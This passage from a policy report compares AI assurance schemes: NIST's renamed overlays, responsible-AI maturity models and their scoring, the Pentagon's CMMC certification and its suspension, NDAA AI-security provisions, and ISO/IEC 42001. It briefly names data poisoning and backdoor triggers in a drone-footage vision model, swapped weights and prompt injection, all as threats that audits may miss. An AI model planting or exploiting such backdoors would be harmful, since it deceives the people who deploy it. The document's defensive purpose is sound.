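The drafts are behind schedule. NIST planned to release a fuller public draft of the profile in 2026, but its project page, *Cyber SI Profile*, lists nothing after the preliminary draft and gives the status as "Reviewing Comments". NIST also planned to publish drafts of the first two overlay documents by the end of June 2026 and finish the series in 2027. On 20 October, the newest document on the overlay project's page was still the January outline. Until NIST publishes more, a supplier can only claim to comply with an unfinished list of examples for the AI overlays.

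NIST has renamed its Control Overlays for Securing AI Systems (COSAiS) project *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems* (COSIS). It did so to comply with the White House's *Inaugurating the Era of Super Intelligence* (2026), an executive order of 29 September that directs federal agencies to write "Super Intelligence" and "SI" instead of "Artificial Intelligence" and "AI". Dickey notes in *AI by any other name?*, a legal analysis, that the order leaves existing legal definitions unchanged for now. Giella (2026) reported in *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies* that some agencies were still using "AI" in December.

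The new name could mislead readers, because "superintelligence" usually means a hypothetical intellect beyond human abilities, while the first overlay covers models that screen résumés and predict when machines will break down. NIST has not changed its earlier documents, so the January outline still uses the old name. Anyone looking for the overlays may therefore need to search for both names.

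## A maturity model built on the NIST framework

A maturity model rates an organisation's practices in stages, according to how regular, systematic and adaptive they are. NIST's AI Risk Management Framework lists outcomes but no way to score progress towards them. *Evolving AI Risk Management* (Dotan, Blili-Hamelin et al., 2024) proposes a scoring method. It can help a company find gaps in its own practices, but it is much less useful to a customer comparing two suppliers, because assessors must decide for themselves what good evidence looks like and the scores describe a company's procedures, not how its AI systems behave.

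### From software contractors to AI

Maturity models became common in technology management in the 1980s. The best known, the Capability Maturity Model for software, grew out of work that began in 1986 at Carnegie Mellon University's Software Engineering Institute. The US government wanted a way to judge software contractors before they had written the software, which it could do by examining how they worked. The model had five levels, from level 1, where a project's success depended largely on the efforts of individuals, to level 5, where the company measured its own work and kept improving it.

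Later models have kept much of this structure. The Cloud Security Alliance's *AI Security Maturity Model* has twelve categories of practice and five levels aligned with the original ones. In June 2026 the security organisation OWASP introduced a model for companies that use AI agents, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Infosecurity Europe* (2026). Companies use such models mainly to assess their current practices and decide what to improve next.

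Dotan and colleagues saw two faults in the existing models for responsible AI. Many assume that all companies improve in the same order. In Microsoft's model, for example, support from senior management comes last, whereas in a small company the founder often starts the work and written policies come later. Many models also use their own categories, which makes the results hard to compare. Technology and consulting firms wrote most of these models, so companies that lobby on AI regulation were also defining good AI governance. Dotan and colleagues instead used NIST's outcomes and did not prescribe an order of improvement.

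### The questionnaire

Dotan and colleagues describe a questionnaire of 60 statements on nine topics, although their published list contains 59. Each statement describes something a company does, such as "We regularly evaluate and document bias and fairness issues". They avoided claims like "Our AI systems are fair", which are much harder to check.

| Life-cycle stage | Topics | Statements listed |
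|---|---|---|
| Planning and design | Mapping impacts, documenting requirements, culture | 14 |
| Data collection and model building | Measuring risk, transparency, management plan, risk mitigation | 35 |
| Deployment | Pre-deployment checks, monitoring | 10 |

An assessor scores the statements for the stage a system has reached and for all earlier stages, so a planned system needs 14 scores and a deployed one needs all 59. Because many practitioners wanted something quicker, assessors may score only the nine topics, and may score the company as a whole instead of each system. For a company with five deployed systems, the detailed version requires 295 scores and the quick version requires nine. Two companies can therefore report results from the same model after very different amounts of scrutiny.

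### Three metrics and one score

The assessor rates each statement or topic as low, medium or high on three metrics.

Coverage is how many of the relevant activities the company carries out. A company that tests security but not fairness has lower coverage of "measuring risk" than one that tests both. Dotan and colleagues explain this metric mainly for whole topics, but an assessor can also apply it to the parts of a single statement.

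Robustness combines six qualities: the work should be regular, follow company-wide policies, have trained staff, have enough resources, adapt to change, and involve senior managers and the main business units. Dotan and colleagues derived these qualities from NIST's implementation tiers, four descriptions of security and privacy programmes that range from "partial" to "adaptive". NIST does not expect every organisation to aim for the top tier.

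Input diversity is the range of people whose views a company seeks. The company would rate high if it chose its fairness measures after consulting civil society groups, a varied sample of customers and its own staff.

Low counts as one point, medium as two and high as three. The total determines the score:

| Total points | Score | Possible ratings, in any order |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1 | Low, low, low |
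| 4–5 | 2 | Medium, low, low; medium, medium, low; high, low, low |
| 6–7 | 3 | Medium, medium, medium; high, medium, low; high, medium, medium; high, high, low |
| 8 | 4 | High, high, medium |
| 9 | 5 | High, high, high |

Of the 27 ways to rate three metrics, 13 produce a score of 3 and only one produces a 5. The middle score therefore covers very different companies. A company that has thorough, well-run tests but consults nobody outside its engineering team scores 3, and so does a company that is mediocre on all three metrics.

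The written evidence therefore matters more than the score. Assessors must explain each score and distinguish evidence that a company does not do something from a lack of evidence.

Dotan and colleagues demonstrated the method by scoring two companies on "measuring risk", using one public document for each. OpenAI's 1,200-word statement on AI safety from April 2023 rated low on all three metrics, for a score of 1. Duolingo's 18-page standards for its English test rated high on coverage, medium on robustness and low on input diversity, for a score of 3.

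These scores depend heavily on what the assessor reads. Dotan and colleagues noted that OpenAI published a much more detailed, 27-page document in December 2023, although it dealt only with catastrophic risks. They also found no sign in Duolingo's document that staff followed the processes it described. An assessor with access to internal records might have scored either company higher or lower.

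### A worked example

Suppose a company sells a triage model like the one in the earlier hospital example. An assessor visits and scores three of the statements.

| Statement and function | Evidence | Coverage | Robustness | Input diversity | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Roles and responsibilities (Govern) | A current chart with an owner for every risk; directors review it each quarter; several departments helped to write it, but no customers | High | High | Medium | 4 |
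| Bias and fairness (Measure) | Reports for most releases compare age groups and sexes, but not patients who need an interpreter; engineers chose the groups | Medium | Medium | Low | 2 |
| Security and resilience (Measure) | One attempted break-in by hired testers two years ago, planned with two hospitals; no checks on training data or weights | Low | Low | Medium | 2 |

The average is 4 for Govern and 2 for Measure. The company has decided who is responsible for its risks but knows fairly little about how large they are.

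A second assessor could rate the same bias reports differently. If she considered reports for most releases highly robust and counted complaints from hospitals as outside input, her ratings would be medium, high and medium. The score would rise to 3 and the Measure average to 2.5, although the company had changed nothing.

Security also counts for little in the questionnaire, since only two of the 59 statements mention it. A company that scored 1 on both and 5 on everything else would average 4.86, even if anyone on its staff could replace the model's weights. Dotan and colleagues also offer averaging by subject, which would give this company a 1 for security. This requires scores for individual statements, so a company that chose the quick version could not do it.

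### Equal averages, different companies

Even when two companies have the same overall average, their strengths may be quite different:

| | Govern | Map | Measure | Manage | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Company A | 5 | 2 | 2 | 3 | 3 |
| Company B | 2 | 3 | 4 | 3 | 3 |

Company A has excellent policies but has done little to identify or measure its risks. Dotan and colleagues warn that strong Govern scores and weak scores elsewhere may be a sign of ethics washing, in which a company writes policies to look responsible and largely fails to carry them out. But large companies often start with policies and carry them out later, so a low Measure score in the first year may mean only that the work has begun recently. If the Measure score is still 2 a year or two later, ethics washing becomes more likely.

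Company B could be a start-up whose engineers test carefully but have written little down. Its good practices might disappear if those engineers left. A hospital choosing between the two companies would still have good reason to prefer B, because B has test results the hospital can read.

Company A's pattern seems to be common. Dotan and colleagues cite a study of large companies in 2022, in which 76 per cent reported commitments to AI ethics, staff working on it or public advocacy for it. Only 9 per cent said they documented their data and models, and 2 per cent said they kept a log of incidents.

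### OWASP's maturity assessment

OWASP built its AI Maturity Assessment (AIMA) on the Software Assurance Maturity Model (SAMM), its older model for secure software. *AI Inside* (Meucci, 2025), a set of slides by the project's leader, describes eight areas, each with three maturity levels: responsible AI, governance, data management, privacy, design, implementation, verification and operations. Companies can assess themselves by answering simple questions, with each answer scored 0 (no maturity), 0.33 (initial), 0.66 (partial) or 1 (full). According to Cyber Compliance Watch's *OWASP AIMA*, each area also has two streams, one for creating and promoting good practice and the other for measuring and improving it.

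AIMA is more useful to security engineers than Dotan and colleagues' questionnaire because it has separate areas for secure design, implementation and testing. However, choosing between its answers also takes a lot of judgement. For example, the triage company produces bias reports for most of its releases and could describe this as either initial or partial maturity.

The guidance for SAMM shows how an assessor could reduce this problem, though it takes more work. OWASP SAMM's *SAMM Assessment Guide* lets assessors gather information from questionnaires, interviews or artefacts such as code, settings and logs, and warns that accuracy usually depends on the assessor's expertise. OWASP SAMM's *Step 2* offers a lightweight assessment and a detailed one based on evidence, but recommends the detailed one only "when you need absolute certainty about the scores". Most SAMM scores may therefore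 rest on what people told the assessor. The SAMM team also discourages companies from giving themselves full marks for activities that do not apply to them. OWASP SAMM's *The Core Team’s Thoughts* attributes most requests to do this to an "inappropriate focus on a single number".

Meucci ranks the answers an AI supplier might give when a customer asks about its maturity, rating an internal assessment report as bad and a certificate of achievement from an AIMA assessment as good. This seems to overrate the certificate. If the supplier assessed itself, the certificate is only what ISO calls a declaration, and a detailed internal report might be more informative. The customer should ask who carried out the assessment and read the answers behind the score.

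The *Self-Assessment Tool* (2026) from the SANS Institute, a security training organisation, uses 15 questions to place a company at one of five stages and takes about ten minutes. SANS advises companies to rate a capability no higher than stage 2 if they cannot produce documents to support it. This is a useful safeguard against companies that claim to run tests but have no record of them, though it would not catch a company with a well-written policy that nobody follows.

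### Levels tied to artefacts

Huang, Halak and Kang (2026), in *A Deterministic and Auditable AI Security Risk Assessment Framework*, leave assessors less freedom. They define 62 controls, specify where to look for evidence of each, and describe what earns a score of 0, 1, 2 or 3. Three of the controls concern tampering:

| Control | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model provenance | Untracked | Stated | Documented | Cryptographically signed |
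| Version verification | None | Hashes only | Signed hashes | Signed, with provenance in a registry |
| Backdoor tests for fine-tuned models | None | Ad hoc | Scheduled | An automatic check in the development process |

The top level for provenance needs little judgement, because an assessor can verify the signature. The middle levels are less clear, because one assessor might regard a paragraph about a model's origins as a statement while another might call it documentation.

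This precision has drawbacks. A signed claim can still be false, and a scheduled backdoor test earns its score even if the test is poor. Huang and colleagues tried the method on the public code repositories of five open-source AI projects and could score only 15 of the 62 controls. They counted missing evidence as a 0, so a project that rehearsed its response to attacks but kept the plan private would get no credit. A rubric based on files also has no good way to credit a company for listening to patients, which Dotan and colleagues would count under input diversity.

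Some of the scores are also easy to raise. Huang and colleagues added an automatic list of components and an automatic code scan to a copy of KServe, software for running models on servers. The scores for those controls rose from 0 to 2 and from 0 to 3. The method also rates how feasible 54 attack techniques would be against a project, and only one of these ratings improved. This small effect is a strength of the method, since adding two files probably should not change a project's security rating much.

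To rate an attack technique, Huang and colleagues limit the credit for each defence to its weakest essential control, where Dotan and colleagues would take an average. The limit prevents good documentation from making up for a missing access control, but it can be too strict. When Huang and colleagues treated every relevant control as essential, all five projects got the worst rating for all 54 techniques, and raising up to eight controls to the top level did not change the ratings. A company should publish the individual scores whichever rule it uses, because an average can hide a serious gap and a strict weakest-link rule can hide real progress.

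*Trustworthy AI Posture (TAIP)* (Lupo, Vo and Locke, 2026) applies a similar demand for artefacts to assurance frameworks themselves. It rates 13 frameworks from 0 to 5 on governance, operations and audit, counting only what each framework explicitly supplies. A framework that merely recommends a risk register gets less credit than one that defines what the register must contain. NIST's AI Risk Management Framework got 0 for audit because it contains no method for turning measurements into a verdict. None of the 13 supplied everything needed for continuous assurance.

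Lupo and colleagues rated their own framework at level 4 on a scale they had designed, which is weak evidence of its quality, but their rule is still a good one. Dotan and colleagues would earn credit under it for their questionnaire and scoring rule but little for evidence, because they do not specify which documents would justify a high rating. An assessor could apply the same rule to companies, giving the triage supplier no credit for bias testing until it handed over a dated report.

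### Do different assessors agree?

Dotan and colleagues expected their scoring guidelines to produce "vast variations" between assessors. While designing the model, they tried it out with start-up leaders, investors, ethics experts and NIST staff, but did not report how closely people's scores matched. They planned to record groups using the model, in order to learn which evidence usually earns which score.

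Huang and colleagues did measure agreement between assessors. Two assessors independently scored 15 controls for each of two projects, using the same versions and the same lists of permitted files. Their scores were identical in 18 of 30 cases (60 per cent) and within one level in 29. Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance agreement and equals 1 when agreement is perfect, was 0.41. Counting near misses as partial agreement raised it to 0.58 or 0.73, depending on the weighting.

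Huang and colleagues consider this stable enough for studies like theirs, but the individual scores are less reassuring. In nine of the 18 cases of exact agreement, both assessors gave a 0. In the 21 cases where at least one assessor gave a score above 0, they agreed exactly only nine times. For both projects, one assessor gave version verification a 1 and the other gave it a 0, although they only had to check whether the project published hashes. Version verification is the control most relevant to swapped weights. The 15 controls assessed did not include those for provenance and backdoor tests.

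Most disagreements arose when a project described a practice but had no separate file to prove it. Huang and colleagues resolved them by having both assessors look again and keeping the lower score if the evidence was still unclear. This rule is sensible for an auditor, but it may make poorly documented projects look worse than they are.

With only two assessors and 30 scores, the true rate of agreement could easily be 10 or 15 percentage points higher or lower. These assessors also had a list of files and a short description of each level. Assessors who have to judge whether a company has "sufficient" resources or "diverse" input would probably agree less often.

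Dotan and colleagues call the subjectivity of their scores "a feature, not a bug". They want assessors to express their judgements in a structured way, so that a company can learn from the reasons behind them. This is a good defence when the company uses the scores internally, since a disagreement between two assessors may reveal a problem worth discussing. It does not help a hospital that requires its suppliers to average at least 3, because the choice of assessor could decide who wins the contract.

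### Do higher scores mean fewer failures?

A maturity score could still be useful to buyers if companies with higher scores had fewer failures. Dotan and colleagues did not test this. They deliberately score a company's processes, not results such as its model's fairness, partly because NIST does the same and partly because they think what counts as fair depends on the setting. Huang and colleagues say their method does not predict how often incidents will occur.

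Some connection is plausible, because a company that regularly compares error rates between groups of patients is more likely to discover that its model performs poorly for one of them. But a score for regular testing does not show that the tests were good or that anyone acted on the results.

A proper study would score many companies and then follow them for a year or more. Researchers would need an outside measure, such as the results of independent tests on each company's systems, rather than just a count of reported incidents, because a mature company keeps better logs and may therefore report more of them. They would also have to account for each company's size and how risky its products are.

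The study would need to be large. Suppose 20 per cent of low-scoring companies have a serious failure in a given year, compared with 10 per cent of high-scoring ones. Researchers would need about 200 companies in each group to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting even this large difference at the usual level of statistical significance. If assessors often disagreed, some companies would be put in the wrong group and the study would need to be even larger.

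### Ethics washing

Dotan and colleagues warn that companies could use their model for ethics washing. They cite Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure stops being a good measure when people make it a target. A company could learn which documents earn high ratings, produce them, and go on selling a harmful system. They also warn that treating the questionnaire as a checklist could misrepresent the company and stop it from improving.

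They reply that companies can game direct measures of harm too. This is true, since a supplier could choose easy test cases to lower its model's miss rate. But that kind of gaming is easier to expose, because the hospital can rerun the test on its own patients' records, whereas an outsider who reads a well-written policy cannot easily tell whether staff follow it.

Requiring evidence for every score is a better safeguard, provided that outsiders can see the evidence. If a company publishes only its average score, readers cannot check it.

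Dotan and colleagues also argue that a voluntary framework puts companies under less pressure to game their scores. This argument is less convincing now than it was in 2024, because Texas gives companies a legal defence for following NIST's framework. It would fail completely if a customer required a minimum score for its contracts, as the Pentagon has done with its own cybersecurity maturity model.

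## The Pentagon's cybersecurity certification and its extension to AI

The US Department of Defense (now also called the Department of War) uses the Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification (CMMC) to check that its contractors protect sensitive information. It created the programme because of evidence that contractors' claims about their own security were often wrong. CMMC took years to set up, and its requirements do not cover most of the ways someone could tamper with an AI model. In December 2025, Congress ordered the department to write security requirements for the AI systems it buys and to build them onto CMMC as far as feasible. Seven months later, the department suspended the outside assessments that were the programme's main purpose.

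### Self-reported security

Defence contractors hold much information that is unclassified but would still help an adversary, such as drawings of aircraft parts. The government calls this controlled unclassified information, or CUI. Since the end of 2017, contractors that hold CUI have had to meet SP 800-171, a NIST standard related to SP 800-53 but shorter. Its 110 requirements cover areas such as passwords, logging, staff training and locked server rooms. Contractors promised to meet them by accepting a contract, and the Pentagon rarely checked whether they did.

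In 2019, the Pentagon's inspector general audited about ten contractors and found that they did not consistently meet the requirements. Some did not use multifactor authentication, which requires proof of identity beyond a password, and some left known vulnerabilities unfixed. The sample was too small to show how common these faults were. In 2022, the security company CyberSheath commissioned a survey of 300 contractors, and 87 per cent reported scores below 70 out of 110. CyberSheath sells help with compliance, so it benefits from evidence of low scores, but the contractors had little reason to understate theirs.

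### From five levels to three

The first version of CMMC, published in January 2020, had five levels and required every contractor it covered to be certified by an outside assessor. It also graded how well a company documented and managed its security work. Contractors complained about the cost, and in November 2021 the department announced a simpler version with three levels. The new version dropped this grading, so CMMC no longer measures maturity in the usual sense, despite its name. Each level is now a longer list of requirements than the one below it.

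| Level | Information protected | Requirements | Who assesses |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Contract details not meant for the public | 15 | The contractor, every year |
| 2 | CUI | The 110 in SP 800-171 | The contractor or an outside assessment firm, depending on the contract, every three years |
| 3 | CUI of most interest to the most capable attackers | The same 110 and 24 more | A government assessment centre, every three years |

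At every level, a senior official of the company must also affirm each year that it still complies.

The non-profit Cyber AB (2026) is the programme's only accreditation body. It authorises the firms that carry out outside level 2 assessments, while the professional association ISACA certifies the individual assessors. An assessment firm must first pass a level 2 assessment by the government centre. It must then put at least three certified assessors on each job, and each assessor needs a government background check that takes several months. The contractor chooses and pays the firm, which creates the usual pressure on impartiality, but the rules forbid a firm to assess a company it has recently advised.

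### How the score works

The 110 requirements in SP 800-171 break down into 320 smaller objectives. An assessor may count a requirement as met only if the contractor satisfies every objective under that requirement.

A contractor starts with 110 points and loses 5, 3 or 1 for each unmet requirement, depending on how much the gap would help an attacker. Up to 44 requirements are worth 5 points, 14 are worth 3 and 51 are worth 1. The remaining requirement, a written security plan, has no point value because the assessment cannot go ahead without it. A contractor that had a plan but met nothing else would score 110 − (44 × 5 + 14 × 3 + 51 × 1) = −203.

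A final certificate requires all 110 points. A contractor with at least 88 points (80 per cent) can get a conditional certificate and then has 180 days to meet the remaining requirements. It can postpone only one-point requirements, with an exception for some encryption faults, and it cannot postpone certain basic ones.

Suppose one company uses multifactor authentication for administrators and remote users but not for staff in the office. It loses 3 points and scores 107, but cannot get even a conditional certificate until it fixes the gap. A second company fails 22 one-point requirements, all of which it may fix later, so it scores 88 and gets a conditional certificate. The second company may not be safer, but the rule prevents a contractor from offsetting a serious gap with many minor successes, which the averages in Dotan and colleagues' maturity model would allow. The Cyber AB considers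 multifactor authentication the most effective single control against the attacks that contractors report.

Contractors have had to report their scores to the department since late 2020, and a false score can make them liable under the False Claims Act, which lets the government recover up to three times its losses from a company that knowingly makes false claims for payment. The defence contractor MORSECORP reported a score of 104 in January 2021. In July 2022 a consultant told the company that its real score was −142, but it did not correct its report until June 2023, after the government had served it with a subpoena. MORSECORP paid $4.6 million in 2025 to settle the case. The law probably deters deliberate lies better than careless overestimates, because the government has to show that the company knew its claim was false or recklessly ignored whether it was true.

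### The rollout and its suspension

According to Greenberg Traurig's *DoD Suspends CMMC Deadlines and Seeks to Reassess Requirements*, the department finalised the programme's rules in October 2024 and began adding CMMC to contracts in November 2025. The first phase relied mainly on self-assessment. A second phase, due on 10 November 2026, would have made outside assessment at level 2 a normal condition of contracts involving CUI.

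On 13 July 2026, the department suspended the second phase. In *Forging the Arsenal of Freedom* (2026), the Department of War said that compliance costs were driving innovative companies out of defence work. It also cited a severe shortage of assessors, and the two later phases are on hold too, according to SmallGovCon's *Department of War Suspends Introduction of Phase Two of CMMC*. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Department of Defense Suspends CMMC Phase II* (2026) reports that contracts may now require only self-assessment at level 1 or 2, and that contracting officers must remove the stricter requirements from existing contracts. The duty to meet SP 800-171 remains, and the government still carries out some assessments itself.

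The programme had too few assessors. By August 2026, about 2,000 contractors had level 2 certificates from outside assessors, and The Cyber AB counted over 110 assessment firms and 1,100 certified assessors. In its 2024 rule, the department estimated that about 76,600 organisations would eventually need such a certificate. Certificates last three years, so this means roughly 25,500 assessments a year. If the 1,100 assessors worked in teams of three, each team would have to complete about 70 assessments a year. The Cyber AB proposes teams of two, which would reduce this to about 46, or nearly one a week. The Cyber AB expected the programme to have enough assessors by the end of 2028.

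Reactions to the suspension largely followed people's interests. *Pentagon pores over heaps of industry feedback on CMMC reform* (Harper, 2026) reports that the department received more than 1,100 responses to its review and that over half favoured the pause. Arrington, a former chief information officer of the department, argued against loosening the standard in *CMMC Works. Now let's sharpen it* (2026). In October a task force outlined short- and medium-term steps to deal with the programme's long-standing problems (*RFI offers path forward for DoD with CMMC*, Federal News Network, 2026). A Florida assessment firm has since sued the Pentagon for bypassing public rulemaking (*Cyber auditor sues Pentagon over pause on CMMC audit requirements*, DiMolfetta, Wilkers and colleagues, 2026).

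For now, the department still relies mostly on self-assessment, the method CMMC was supposed to replace. Poireault (2026) reports in *US Defense Contractors Admit Their CMMC Scores May Not Be Accurate* that contractors' reported scores reached a record high in August 2026, but that contractors doubted the scores were accurate. The Cyber AB has an obvious interest in outside assessment, but it is candid that its own self-assessments were less rigorous than the practice assessment it paid for and the government assessment that followed. It points out that security staff who report a fault to their managers may seem to be confessing to poor work.

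### What Congress ordered for AI

Section 1513 of the National Defense Authorization Act for fiscal year 2026, the annual defence policy law, requires the Pentagon to write a security framework for AI. The text, in AGORA's *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1513* (2025), covers any AI system that the Pentagon acquires and the components used to make and run it, including source code, model weights, training data and the software that tests whether the system is trustworthy. The requirements will apply to companies that develop, deploy, store or host such systems under an agreement with the Pentagon. They would cover both a laboratory that supplies a model and a cloud company that hosts it. They probably would not cover a shipbuilder whose staff use a commercial chatbot to draft letters, because the Pentagon has not acquired the chatbot.

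The framework must cover insider threats, staff training, data poisoning and other supply-chain risks, tampering, theft, and continuous monitoring. Its requirements must be proportional to the harm that theft or tampering could do. The strictest requirements, for the most capable systems, must give protection similar to that of national security systems, such as those the government uses for intelligence and military command. The framework resembles the security levels that Banerjee and Aarne want from NIST, except that contractors would have to comply.

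Congress also told the department to weigh the security benefits against the cost of slowing AI development. Basumallik, Jumper and Arnold (2026), in *The NDAA*, expect the department to favour speed, because the defence secretary wrote in a January 2026 strategy memo that "speed wins". They urge Congress to check that the department takes risks such as tampering seriously.

The department must build the framework as an extension of its existing security frameworks, including CMMC, but only "to the maximum extent feasible". Section 1513 does not require outside assessors, so the department could comply by adding AI requirements to contracts and letting companies assess themselves.

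Crowell & Moring's *CMMC for AI?* (2026) points out that the law sets no deadline for the framework. It required only a progress report to congressional committees by 16 June 2026, which the department did not have to publish. A companion provision, section 1512 (AGORA, *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1512*, 2025), called for a department-wide policy on AI security within 180 days and a report by the end of August. As of early December 2026, the department did not appear to have published the framework or either report. A supplier preparing for section 1513 therefore has little to work from except the law and NIST's unfinished drafts.

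### What a level 2 assessor would miss

Suppose a company trains a model to recognise vehicles in drone footage for the Army. The footage is controlled unclassified information (CUI), but the company also uses millions of ordinary photographs from the web. A level 2 assessor would check who can open the footage, whether the company fixes vulnerabilities on its servers, and whether it keeps logs. These security measures would make it harder for a hacker to steal the footage or break in and replace the model.

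The assessor would have no reason to ask where the web photographs came from or to test the model for backdoors. NIST wrote SP 800-171 to protect the confidentiality of CUI and left out controls that do not directly serve that purpose, including SI-07, which covers software and information integrity. Level 3 partly fills this gap by requiring companies to verify critical software with methods such as cryptographic signatures, but a signature on the weights would not reveal that someone had poisoned the photographs. The company could score 110 and still deliver a model that fails to recognise any tank with a particular mark on its roof.

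Section 1513 addresses this problem directly, but its requirements on poisoning would be hard to fit into CMMC. CMMC scores each requirement as met or unmet, and nobody can yet set a credible pass mark for clean data. Requirements to record data sources, sign weights and have two people approve each release would fit much better.

Section 1533 of the same law comes closer to assessing the models themselves. According to Basumallik and colleagues, it requires the department to develop a standard assessment framework for models by June 2027 and to assess its major AI systems by January 2028. A system counts as major only if at least 500 people in the department use it each year. A model used by a small intelligence unit could fall below this threshold and still be far more dangerous if compromised.

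### Time and cost

CMMC began with a provision in the defence policy law for fiscal year 2020, which Congress passed in December 2019. It first appeared in contracts almost six years later. An AI framework that took equally long would reach contracts in late 2031. The department could solve the easier problems sooner if it required safeguards that are already mature, such as signed weights, and added others as the research improves, instead of waiting for a complete framework.

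The department estimated in 2024 that an outside level 2 assessment would cost a small company about $105,000 over three years, including the annual affirmations. This excludes the cost of meeting SP 800-171, because contractors already had to do that. The Cyber AB considers meeting SP 800-171 much the larger burden. Its own main expenses included an outside security provider and a special government version of Microsoft's cloud service, and its staff had to write many policies and procedures. If this is typical, suspending outside assessments saves small companies money mainly when they had been neglecting existing requirements.

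The Cyber AB argues that small companies can cope, since about 80 per cent of the assessment firms are small businesses and have passed the same assessment. But these firms specialise in security compliance, so the work is much easier for them than for a machine shop or a start-up with ten engineers. The Cyber AB more usefully suggests that the government or a large contractor provide a secure computing environment in which small suppliers can work. This could suit AI well, because a start-up that trained its model there would not have to build its own defences for the weights, although it would still be responsible for its data.

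### A fixed list and a changing technology

The department still uses revision 2 of SP 800-171, from 2020, although NIST replaced it in May 2024. The CMMC rule names revision 2, and changing that would require new rulemaking. Keeping the requirements fixed makes sense because contractors need to know what they will be assessed against and assessors need time to learn it. Requirements from 2020 are still mostly sound for passwords and locked doors, but a list of AI attacks from that year would have missed prompt injection, because almost nobody had yet connected a language model to email or company documents.

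CMMC's requirements have a large gap even in ordinary security. According to Harper, Kirsten Davies, the department's chief information officer, told a conference that CMMC did not mention how to protect a manufacturing line. A company could pass by protecting its drawings and still lose weeks of production to an attack on its machines.

A contractor that significantly changes a certified network must pay for another complete assessment, even if its three-year certification has not expired. The Cyber AB warns that this discourages companies from modernising or adding security. It proposes "delta" assessments, which would cover only the change, and lighter reporting for companies that monitor their controls continuously.

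Delta assessments would be easier for networks than for models. An assessor who knows which server a company replaced can usually work out which requirements the change affects, but a model update would require a broad set of new tests.

### Does certification reduce incidents?

There is little public evidence on whether CMMC certificates prevent breaches, and most are less than two years old. The best-known figures on outcomes come from Cyber Essentials, a British government scheme launched in 2014. It covers five basic areas: firewalls, secure settings, software updates, access control and malware protection. For the ordinary certificate, a company answers a questionnaire and a certification body reviews the answers. A stricter version, Cyber Essentials Plus, adds technical tests.

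The British government cites insurance data in which organisations with the Cyber Essentials controls made 92 per cent fewer claims than others. The controls probably account for some of this difference, because criminals often exploit the weaknesses that the scheme addresses. But companies choose whether to get certified, and careful companies are more likely to do so. Those companies may also train their staff better and keep better backups, which would reduce claims even without a certificate.

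An example shows how large this effect could be. Suppose that 2 per cent of careful companies and 8 per cent of careless ones make a claim each year, and that certification changes nothing. If 90 per cent of certified companies and 40 per cent of uncertified ones are careful, then 2.6 per cent of certified companies and 5.6 per cent of uncertified ones will make a claim. Certified companies would make 54 per cent fewer claims even though the certificate had no effect. Careful and careless companies would have to differ much more than this for selection to explain the whole 92 per cent.

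The insurance could also bias the comparison. Small British organisations that certify all their operations can get a free policy with a limit of £25,000. Some may forget they have it, and small companies may attract fewer expensive attacks. A fair comparison would match companies by size, industry and type of policy, and would ideally include their claims from before certification.

Even a well-controlled result for Cyber Essentials would provide little evidence about section 1513, because insurance claims mostly reflect crimes that victims notice, such as ransomware and fraud. A spy who copies model weights or plants a backdoor tries to avoid detection, so a company could suffer the worst kind of AI breach and never make a claim.

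Section 1513 requires the department's plan to include measures of effectiveness, and a phased rollout would be a good opportunity to collect them. The department could randomly choose which of a set of similar contracts get the AI requirements first, then have government teams try to steal or alter the models under both the early and late contracts. If the attacks succeeded at least as often under the early contracts, the department would have reason to change the requirements before extending them to everyone.

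## Certificates companies can buy: ISO/IEC 42001 and AIUC-1

Companies that sell AI can buy certificates from private auditors without waiting for a customer such as the Pentagon to set requirements. ISO/IEC 42001 is an international standard for how an organisation manages its AI, and AIUC-1 is a start-up's standard for individual AI agents. An auditor can certify a company to ISO/IEC 42001 without testing any of its models. AIUC-1 requires tests, but the start-up that runs them also issues the certificates and earns money from insurance for certified agents. Under both standards, the company seeking certification chooses what the certificate will cover.

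### What ISO/IEC 42001 requires

ISO and the IEC published ISO/IEC 42001 in December 2023. Its structure closely follows that of ISO/IEC 27001, their standard for managing information security, but it also covers the harm an organisation's AI could do to other people. The requirements are in seven clauses:

| Clause | What the organisation must do |
|---|---|
| 4. Context | Decide what the management system covers and whose interests it affects |
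| 5. Leadership | Adopt an AI policy and assign responsibilities |
| 6. Planning | Assess risks and impacts, choose controls and set objectives |
| 7. Support | Provide resources, competent staff and documents |
| 8. Operation | Carry out the plans and repeat the assessments |
| 9. Performance evaluation | Measure results, run internal audits and hold management reviews |
| 10. Improvement | Correct failures and keep improving the system |

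An annex to ISO/IEC 42001 lists 38 controls under nine objectives, on subjects such as data, suppliers and the life cycle of AI systems. A company does not have to apply them all, as Mohandas explains in a guide for the association Women in CyberSecurity, but it must justify each inclusion or exclusion in a statement of applicability. According to Splunk's *What Is ISO 42001 for AI?*, a second annex gives advice on carrying out the controls, and the company may adopt, modify or ignore that advice.

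Two certified companies can therefore have quite different safeguards, as with ISO/IEC 27001. Even a control that both apply may not protect them equally. For example, a company could keep careful records of where its data came from, to meet one control, without checking the data for poisoning.

### From scope to renewal

A company first decides what it wants certified. Sensiba's *Defining Your ISO/IEC 42001 Audit Scope*, a guide from an audit firm, advises companies to decide their role first, then which AI systems to include, and then which departments, processes and locations. CertPro's *ISO 42001 Scope* calls the choice of systems the "first and most consequential scoping decision". A company with ten AI products could seek a certificate for only one.

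The audit has two stages. In stage 1, the certifier reviews the company's documents and judges whether it is ready. In stage 2, the auditors use interviews, records and a sample of the AI systems to check whether staff follow the documents. The certificate follows the same three-year cycle as one for ISO/IEC 27001. Each yearly surveillance audit typically covers about a third of the management system, according to the online guide *ISO/IEC 42001:2023* (2026), and the certifier examines the full scope again in the third year.

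Amazon Web Services announced an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate in November 2024 that covered Amazon Bedrock, Amazon Q Business, Amazon Textract and Amazon Transcribe. Anthropic announced one in January 2025. By August 2026, the coding tool Cursor also listed ISO/IEC 42001 among its certificates, according to ConductAtlas' *Cursor Security Practices* (2026), a record of changes to the company's published policy. Cursor provides the certificates on request. Customers should ask for them, because the name of the standard does not show which systems the auditors examined.

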